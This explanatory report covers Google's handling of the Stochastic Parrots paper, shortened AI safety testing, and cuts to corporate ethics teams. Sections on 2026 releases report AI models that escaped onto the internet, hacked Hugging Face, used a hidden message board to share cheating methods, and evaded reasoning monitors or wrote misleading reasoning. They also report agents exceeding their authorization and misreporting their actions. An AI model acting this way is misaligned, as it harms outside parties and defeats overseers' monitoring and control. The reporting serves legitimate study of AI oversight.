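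"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the environmental harm from training language models. One earlier study estimated that training a model while automatically searching for the best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The paper asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan, who are exposed to flooding, to bear the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

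Another objection is that even a large amount of web text does not represent everyone. Developers chose the training text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of US users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data can make this worse. One dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, and this filter would also remove many pages by and for gay and transgender people. A further objection is that nobody can properly document a dataset that is too large to inspect.

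The paper also argues that these models do not understand language, because they learn only from the form of text, not its meaning. It uses the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may trust text that nobody is responsible for. The paper mentions a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

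"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes fairly mild recommendations. Developers should first consider the environmental impact and financial cost, collect only as much data as they can document, and imagine how a project might fail before they begin it. But the paper also encourages research that doesn't depend on ever larger models, and Google was planning to build larger ones. Google's language model BERT already helped run its search engine, which had brought in $26.3 billion in the most recent quarter.

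The parrot description fits the models of 2020 much better than those of 2026. That has little bearing on the dispute, because a company that let its researchers publish only criticism that later proved right would have to forbid most criticism.

### From approval to dismissal

Gebru described the paper to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, in October 2020, while she was drafting it. He replied that it was not his area but he would learn from reading it. She submitted it for internal review on October 7 and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. Gebru and her co-authors then sent it to an academic conference on fairness and technology.

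About six weeks later, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Product leaders and others at Google had found the paper unacceptable, but Gebru recalls Kacholia being vague about why. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a list of criticisms of the paper, with instructions to read it to her but not send it, and he did so on Thanksgiving Day. According to her notes, the criticisms included that the paper handled some topics "casually" and was too bleak. The list also included a claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru sent back six pages the next day, asking how she could revise the paper.

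On December 1, after Kacholia had asked again for confirmation, Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the other to an internal mailing list for women in Google's main AI lab and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. In it, Gebru accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results.

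Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions on December 2 and ended her employment immediately, adding that parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

By December 4 more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter of protest (Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). On December 16 the rest of the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to bring Gebru back and remove Kacholia from their reporting chain. They said their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests" (Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*).

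Google locked Mitchell out of its systems on January 19, 2021, and dismissed her on February 19.

### What the documents settle

Google maintains that Gebru resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her. The most important document, her email setting out her conditions, was still unpublished when Data Center Dynamics covered the dispute, but both sides describe it in much the same way. Kacholia told Gebru that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." In an email to staff the next day, Dean wrote that Gebru would "work on an end date" if Google did not meet her demands.

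Gebru conditionally offered to leave later, and Google made her leave immediately. Vice argues that California law counts this as a firing, because the employer ends the job before the date the employee has chosen. Gebru had not yet chosen a date, which makes "resigned" an even less accurate description. Google was entitled to refuse her conditions, but it also declined her proposal to discuss a leaving date.

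There is less agreement about the review. Dean objected that the authors had given Google one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for reviewers' comments. Gebru's colleagues replied with figures from Google's own review system, reported by Vice, showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. These colleagues were not neutral, but if their figures are right, Google seldom enforced its two-week rule. Dean also conceded in his email that somebody at Google had approved the paper, so although the authors may have broken a rule, they did not submit it without the company's knowledge.

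Dean also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", such as newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, which is based on the draft, the paper listed 128 references. It mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and to measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Dean may have been right that the section on energy missed some recent work. Missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, though, and one of its authors, University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had only ever checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's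 exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

The published version confirms that Google made employees remove their names. It lists only four authors, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", although according to its acknowledgments it is the work of seven. In a set of slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) later named all seven, including Mitchell and three colleagues whom the published paper credits only for their comments. Google could stop its employees from signing the paper but could not stop its publication, because Bender was a tenured professor elsewhere. The paper might never have been published if all seven had worked for Google.

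The documents do not establish who decided to stop the paper or why. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Others suspected that rival responsible AI teams felt the authors were intruding on their territory. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. She had also clashed with managers and colleagues over the treatment of women and Black employees, and one researcher thought her behavior "very far outside the norm". Google told Simonite that managers had withheld their feedback from her partly because they feared she would spread it around the company.

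These explanations could all be partly true. Dean's encouragement in October suggests that Google did not object to such research in principle. But if Gebru's notes are accurate, one complaint was that Google had engineered its products to avoid the problems the paper described, which was a defense of the products and had little to do with scholarship.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell's case is harder to judge. Google told reporters that her account had been used to take thousands of files and share them with several outside accounts, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). When Google dismissed her, it cited breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, involving confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, 2021). Mitchell said she had used automated software to search her emails for examples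 of discrimination against Gebru. Her union was concerned that Google was retaliating.

Neither side denies that Mitchell ran the software. They disagree about what she took and whether her reason excused it, which only the files could settle. Many companies would dismiss someone for sending confidential documents outside, whatever that person's job, so Mitchell's case is weaker evidence than Gebru's about whether Google tolerated criticism. Her case also shows how difficult it can be for employees who suspect discrimination, because the evidence they need is usually on the employer's computers.

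### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had tightened its control over research papers well before the dispute. Dave and Dastin of the news agency Reuters described the new procedure in December 2020, using internal documents and interviews. Three employees said it had begun in June. Until then, according to current and former staff, Google had checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Now researchers also had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they worked on any of dozens of sensitive topics. The list included:

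- face analysis, and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation
- systems that recommend content
- bias in Google's own services
- China, Iran, Israel, religion and the oil industry
- COVID-19, insurance, home security and self-driving vehicles

Google stated on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". This concern is reasonable for a company of Google's size, but it covers Google's reputation as well as the public's welfare.

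In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Shortly before a paper on recommendation systems was published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide the real challenges. The authors removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube. The draft had warned that recommendation systems could promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published paper explains how they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The final version did not credit any Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine.

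Another paper showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Its review took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, and the authors removed a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. Simonite describes an internal email, probably about this paper, in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini compared the lawyers' changes to "Big Brother stepping in" and objected that they played down the problem and left out Google's own technology. A company lawyer might reasonably object to computer scientists giving legal opinions about their employer, but playing down the technical problem is much harder to justify.

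Ethics workers at many companies want to see projects early and be able to insist on changes. Google's legal and public relations staff had both powers when they reviewed research that might have exposed harm. Reuters could not determine whether the parrots paper went through this review. Dean counted more than 200 Google papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and the known cases are a small share of them. Reporters could find only the cases that employees told them about, and if researchers dropped a topic after an early talk with the lawyers, there would be no paper to count.

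### The new center under Marian Croak

On February 18, 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering and one of its few senior Black executives. Croak would manage ten teams and report to Dean, according to Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021). She was a plausible choice, since Gebru had told her about the parrots paper the previous fall and Croak had found it interesting and asked for a copy. But Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* quoted a member of the Ethical AI team who complained that they were "the last to know about a massive reorganisation". Croak said she wanted people to talk about these subjects "in a more diplomatic way".

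Dean apologized for how Google had handled Gebru's exit, but not for the decision about the paper. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says that "after a prominent researcher left", the company made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, and assigned human resources specialists to some sensitive departures. Gebru had asked for a more transparent review in the email that led to her exit, so Google seems to have accepted part of her complaint. But a Google source told Simonite that researchers with projects on sensitive or commercial topics would also need more input from lawyers and product teams. That could give product teams more influence over research into their own products.

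By March 2022, Google still had more than 200 people working on AI ethics across Croak's center and its Responsible Innovation team, according to *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022). The Ethical AI team had about a dozen people, and Google described it as a small part of a large operation. That may be accurate, but the team mattered because it was more independent than the others. Bengio, who had managed and often supported the team's leaders, left for Apple.

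### How much one case can show

The case shows that Google could withdraw its approval of a critical paper after six weeks, on the advice of people whose names it kept secret, and that the authors could not appeal. Google already had a set of published principles, a well-known ethics team and a head of research who had encouraged the work, but these did not protect the paper.

A single case can't establish how often this happens. Dean pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. The dispute became famous partly because it was unusual, and the long conflict over race and gender makes the paper's effect hard to isolate. If 41 percent of approvals really came after the deadline, Google could check its records for how many of those papers it later ordered authors to withdraw. If this was the only one, the late submission was probably not the real reason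 for the order.

Gebru's earlier experience at Microsoft was different. In February 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, published evidence that face-analysis software from Microsoft and IBM was nearly perfect at identifying the gender of white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had given her managers little warning, but the only consequence was that a product manager questioned her. Microsoft's research lab put the *New York Times* story about the study on its homepage. The lab's tradition of independence from the rest of the business may explain the difference, but Microsoft also had much less money at stake in face analysis than Google had in search.

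Most evidence about the effect on other researchers comes from what people said at the time. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on ethics research at companies, and some Google researchers expected closer policing. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at Google, resigned. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at a Canadian university, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. In May 2021, Dean admitted that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

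A chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists mostly of papers that nobody writes. The ethics workers who spoke to Ali and colleagues two years later were cautious, but they had other reasons to be, such as non-disclosure agreements and unstable jobs. Comparing company research from before and after 2020, both on the companies' own products and on other subjects, would provide better evidence.

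By 2023 Google was bringing its chatbot, Bard, to the public, and the paper's writers and their former colleagues had a larger audience. In Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future*, Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, described her role at Google as doing "basic due diligence" on a technology in which the company was investing heavily. She had wanted to raise the problems before language models took off. Alex Hanna, a former member of the team, called the work "pretty prescient". They were defending their own work, but the chatbots that followed did have problems with bias and false information.

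Gebru founded an independent institute in December 2021, and Hanna later joined it. Researchers there don't need Google's permission to publish. But jobs outside the big companies are scarcer and worse paid, and few other institutions have comparable data and computing power. An outside researcher also can't easily talk privately with a Gmail engineer about a feature that needs fixing.

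## How release schedules have shortened testing and review

Google's managers disliked criticism of language models in 2020, but they were also slow to release a chatbot built on one. The company demonstrated a fluent chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 and then let only small groups of outsiders try it. This caution put Google at a disadvantage when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. CNBC reported that Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean defended the cautious approach at a staff meeting two weeks later, arguing that a company people rely on for search has more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up does. By January 2023 the New York Times had seen an internal presentation proposing a "green lane", in which ethics reviewers would approve AI products faster.

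### Bard and Bing

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before its release had found dangerous answers, such as plane-landing advice that would have led to a crash. Members of the responsible innovation team, which made the first assessment of sensitive projects, wrote that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. According to Bloomberg, the team's director, Jen Gennai, overruled them.

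Gennai gave a different account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. In both accounts, Bard's reviewers advised against the launch, someone more senior read their advice, and the launch went ahead. Google reviewed Bard before release, but the reviewers lacked the authority to stop a product the company badly wanted.

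Microsoft had moved even faster, releasing a chatbot inside its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. It said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, that it had not fully expected people to use a search tool for entertainment, and that real use was the only way to improve such a product.

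Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022 without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to review major releases. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had mixed in results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

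### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leadership set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. To meet that date, the safety team felt pressure to complete a new procedure in a week, one that tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarizes a Washington Post report based on three sources. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post, whose report the Sun Journal reprinted.

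Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI conceded the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes a more candid member of the team that ran the tests, who said the schedule had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking how it did this work.

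These statements are compatible if staff completed every planned test by working very long hours. OpenAI later rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its own policy allowed release, and nobody has identified a catastrophic ability that the testers missed. The party invitations are still a bad sign, because they suggest that managers expected the tests to confirm a decision they had already made. In June, OpenAI did postpone GPT-4o's new voice mode by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content.

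### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now normally gave its staff and outside groups only days to test a new model. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes this to eight people. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

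Short testing windows are also common at Anthropic, at least for outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures for Anthropic's Claude models from the companies' own documents.

| Model | Whose testing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | Six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk | One week |
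| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Seven days from access to launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's staff had presumably been testing Claude for much longer than the British institute had. GPT-4 was also a bigger step from its predecessor than Opus 4.6 was, and a small update may need less testing. But companies now release models so often (Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5) that they can't test one for six months without changing their schedules.

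Outside testing before release was rare in 2023, and although more people now test each model, they get little time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before their release, and then apparently had no special access for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. By late 2025 one developer was working with nine outside organizations, but the longest continuous access it gave any of them was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

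Some testers complained in July 2026 that they were getting days of access where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Even then, they often had to share a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they could not run large tests before the release.

Because pre-release testing by the UK institute is voluntary, a company can also release a model without it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had withheld access from the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had recently published a report on unauthorized behavior by an earlier Mythos model. The timing is awkward for Anthropic but doesn't establish a motive. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT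 reports* suggests waiting for the next launch to see whether this was a policy or a single decision.

### Late model cards

Outsiders mostly learn about a company's tests from its model cards, which some developers call system cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card 22 days later, on April 16. Google said that the first version was "experimental" and that it had tested the model internally before release. The label did not change the risk to people who used the model during those three weeks. OpenAI took longer with GPT-4o, publishing its system card in August 2024, almost three months after the launch.

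A company that publishes a system card late may still have run its tests on time, but outsiders can't check, and their criticism arrives when the company has little reason to change anything. Cards rushed out to meet a launch date contain mistakes, though. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, September 3, and by the end of the month had corrected some medical test results and added warnings about how much its alignment tests could prove. An early card with a public list of corrections is still far more useful than a polished one three months later.

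### Instant decisions at Meta

Under a plan that Allyn and Bond described in May 2025, Meta shortened review by using software to make instant decisions on most product updates, which human reviewers used to approve. The automated reviews could cover sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, according to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and kept human experts for novel and complex issues.

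Both descriptions could be accurate, because most updates to a large app are small, and 90 percent of them may well be low-risk even in a sensitive area. There is also a reasonable argument for automation, since a person who reviews hundreds of trivial changes has less time for the few that matter. A former Facebook policy director told NPR that moving quickly without losing quality would require more AI, with checks by humans. But a former Meta executive warned in the same report that the change would create higher risks, a warning TechRepublic quoted in its headline, *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*.

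In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC doubts that software can judge the risks of a new feature, because doing so takes knowledge from several disciplines. Meta could settle much of this by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals and publishing how often they disagreed with the software. Meta usually responds that it has spent over $8 billion on privacy, but that doesn't show whether the software can judge risk.

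### Releases that OpenAI delayed in 2026

The clearest cases of safety concerns delaying a major release also date from 2026, and they followed a serious failure of testing. In May and June, OpenAI models that were supposed to be solving cybersecurity problems set up a hidden message board, swapped ways to cheat, and escaped onto the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Staff closed the breach, but two days later the models escaped again without anyone noticing. OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

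Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked outside companies during tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed speed, saying companies were "not taking the time to do things well". Security experts said ordinary precautions, such as running the tests on computers with no outside connection, could have prevented this. These precautions would have taken time to set up, but far less than the months a full review can take.

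OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and it slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed:

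- It isolated the computers on which models run code, and kept many experiments on hold until they met the new rules.
- Automated monitors checked the models' reasoning and actions, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.
- If a serious alert came in and staff could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the work.

Further tests confirmed the concern when Astra built a working attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer behind it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But when OpenAI recreated the hardest tasks from the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56 percent of the time. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks,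 compared with 59 percent for the older model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the August announcement, and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI knew at release that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors rely on, and could sometimes evade them when testers told it to, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI responded that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. That is reasonable if the tests are reliable, but OpenAI acknowledged within a week that finding no failures in them did not prove the model reliable elsewhere.

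The next delay is stronger evidence that reviewers had authority. On September 28, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was more persistent at finishing tasks than its predecessor, but worse at staying within what it was authorized to do and at reporting what it had done. Seven weeks after holding it back, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the model that followed.

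Here a test found a problem and a product did not ship, though critics can fairly point to the circumstances. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and it had halted training for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, so the delay probably hurt OpenAI less than holding back the original would have.

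Competition doesn't explain the August slowdown very well. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, and both companies were preparing to go public. The race model predicts that OpenAI would have sped up under those conditions.

### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

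By November 2026 some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that any amount of testing would be enough for a safe release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been hard or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

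OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The sources were anonymous, and "many" could be a small share of two large companies. But their account is more believable because it describes the kind of weakness that OpenAI itself had reported in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic is also right about internal models. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, according to MacRumors (2026), so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it widely. An internal model has no launch date, which should reduce the pressure on reviewers, but it has no public users to report faults, and the company has less reason to publish a system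 card for it.

### The case for gradual release

Companies have a serious argument for releasing a product before they fully understand it. A few hundred testers can't anticipate what millions of people will do with a chatbot. A company that releases it in stages, monitors it closely and fixes problems may therefore have a safer product than one that tests it privately for another six months.

The idea of releasing a model in stages goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced it but published only a small version, because people might use the full one for fake news or spam. It published larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. In November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, OpenAI published the full model.

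A staged release is useful only if somebody has to read the results of each stage before the next one starts. GPT-2's release took nine months, and OpenAI could have stopped at each stage. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations first and to all paying users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days may be enough to catch a fault that annoys thousands of people at once, but hardly anyone can study misuse in that time. Bing's trial in India lasted longer and produced a warning, yet Microsoft launched more widely with much the same fault.

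Gradual release also works poorly for some harms. Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations overnight, but a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI recognized this in July 2025, when it postponed a downloadable model to run more safety tests, as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported. It released the model in August. Gradual release is also a poor way to find out whether a model helps people make weapons, because one success could be a catastrophe. Nor is it a good way to find out whether a model treats job applicants unfairly, because the people it rejects may never know why.

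METR's work gives the argument some support from outside the companies. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) concluded that testing before release could not establish whether a model was behaving better or had just learned to evade its monitors. Telling the two apart takes deep access to the company's internal systems and records of how the model behaves in use. More days of testing before launch would not be enough, although this is a reason to add monitoring rather than to cut the testing.

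The other defense is that automated tests need fewer days. This must be partly true, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, a job that would take people weeks. But automation helps most with dangers somebody has already thought of. The testers who spoke to Axios also said bigger tests were becoming too expensive to run, and models increasingly cheat or recognize when they are being tested.

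### Telling faster testing from less testing

A company can shorten testing by working faster or by doing less. It works faster if it runs the same tests on the finished model in a week instead of a month, and does less if it drops tests, or tests an early version and ships a later one. The number of days doesn't show which happened, but dated records of each test, the version tested and the staff hours spent would. The companies already have most of this information.

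It would also help to know when testers find the serious faults. Cutting an eight-week test to one week loses little if testers would find 18 of 20 serious faults in the first week, but it misses more than half if they would find only eight. The GPT-4 tester's account of dangerous capabilities that took two months to find suggests that many faults turn up late, but it covers one person's experience with one model, before much of the automation. A company could find out without delaying a release by keeping testers on the model for two months afterward and publishing what they found each week.

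## What happened to ethics teams when companies cut costs or reorganised

In March 2023, four weeks after releasing its Bing chatbot, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team. Twitter had already laid off nearly all of its ethics team, and Meta had broken up one of its two. The effect on the work depends on what happened to the people, though all three changes looked like cuts from outside. A company can abolish a team, laying off its members and leaving nobody clearly responsible for their work. It can disperse the team, in which case most members stay and join product groups. Or it can keep the team together and change whom it reports to.

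| Team | Staff | What the company did | Reason it gave | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's META team | About half a dozen or more; one stayed | Abolished it, November 2022 | Company-wide savings | Unknown |
| Amazon's ethical AI unit at Twitch | Unknown | Abolished it, March 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | About 30 in 2020, about 7 after October 2022 | Transferred most members, then abolished the rest in March 2023 | Ethics work belongs in product teams | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
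| Meta's Responsible Innovation team | About two dozen | Dispersed it, September 2022 | None specific; Meta was cutting costs | Mostly product teams |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | Unknown | Dispersed it, November 2023 | To bring staff closer to core products | Mostly generative AI |
| Google's Responsible Innovation team | Unknown, but growing in 2022 | Moved it to the compliance office, 2022 | More centralized governance | Stayed with the team |
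| Google's AI responsibility team | About 90 | Moved it from DeepMind to global affairs, September 2026 | To bring responsibility teams closer together | Stayed with the team |

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. It belonged to the company's AI organization, under corporate vice president John Montgomery. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the ethics and society team helped designers apply them. A former member said people would look at the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team wrote rules where none existed. It also invented Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how an AI product could hurt people.

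In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers found that typing an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, the team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where those artists could sell their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft says it did modify the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true if the company chose cheaper changes. The team also warned in the memo about damage to Microsoft's brand. Ethics workers elsewhere found this kind of argument effective, but the people most at risk here were artists, who were not Microsoft's customers.

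The same month, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. Montgomery explained the decision to staff in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said the pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the company's negative effects on society. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same". He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into product teams. On March 6, about five months later, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

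The recording is unusually good evidence that competition shrank this team, because Montgomery was talking to colleagues rather than to the public. He also gave the companies' usual argument, that ethics work does more good inside product teams. He may have believed both explanations, but only competition explains the timing. Microsoft could have moved these people into product teams in any year, but the pressure to release OpenAI's models was new. The financial incentive was also new. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

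Microsoft replied that it had been adding people to this work for six years, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It told Bove that "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics. It also pointed out, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, that the team it closed had fewer than ten members. That was true, but only because Microsoft had removed about three quarters of the team the previous October.

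The larger claim holds up better, because the Office of Responsible AI survived, Microsoft's count of responsible AI staff rose that year, and sensitive-use reviews have become more frequent since. Microsoft kept its formal review procedure but lost a group that helped designers understand it. Product teams may have taken over that job, particularly now that software shows them which requirements apply. But Montgomery's assurance about the team itself lasted five months, and the remaining members said that even during that time they were too few to carry out their plans.

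### Twitter and Twitch

Twitter's ethics team was called META, short for Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, and was unrelated to the company Meta. Twitter formed it in 2021 to audit its own algorithms, and recruited respected researchers who had openly criticized large technology companies, according to Gizmodo (2022). Under Rumman Chowdhury, the team ran what Gizmodo calls the first algorithmic bias bounty, a contest for outsiders to find bias in one of Twitter's algorithms. Its research also led Twitter to give up automatic photo cropping.

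Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and about a week later the company laid off all but one member of its AI ethics team. An email to employees described the layoffs as an effort to put Twitter "on a healthy path". Musk also wanted to save as much as $1 billion a year on infrastructure. Twitter did not respond when Gizmodo asked whether any work on AI accountability would continue.

Members of the team had expected this, and Bove reports that they hurried to publish months of research in the weeks before Musk took over. Their published findings remain available, but the team could no longer audit new algorithms or argue with the engineers who built them. Former employees said the team had also been working on important research into political bias.

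The META team had enough authority to get a feature removed. But it depended on the support of executives who then lost control of the company, and no law or binding rule required the new owner to keep the team. Musk's Twitter also cut its whole human rights team, which had investigated abuse of journalists and activists on the platform, so the company seems to have regarded this kind of work as dispensable.

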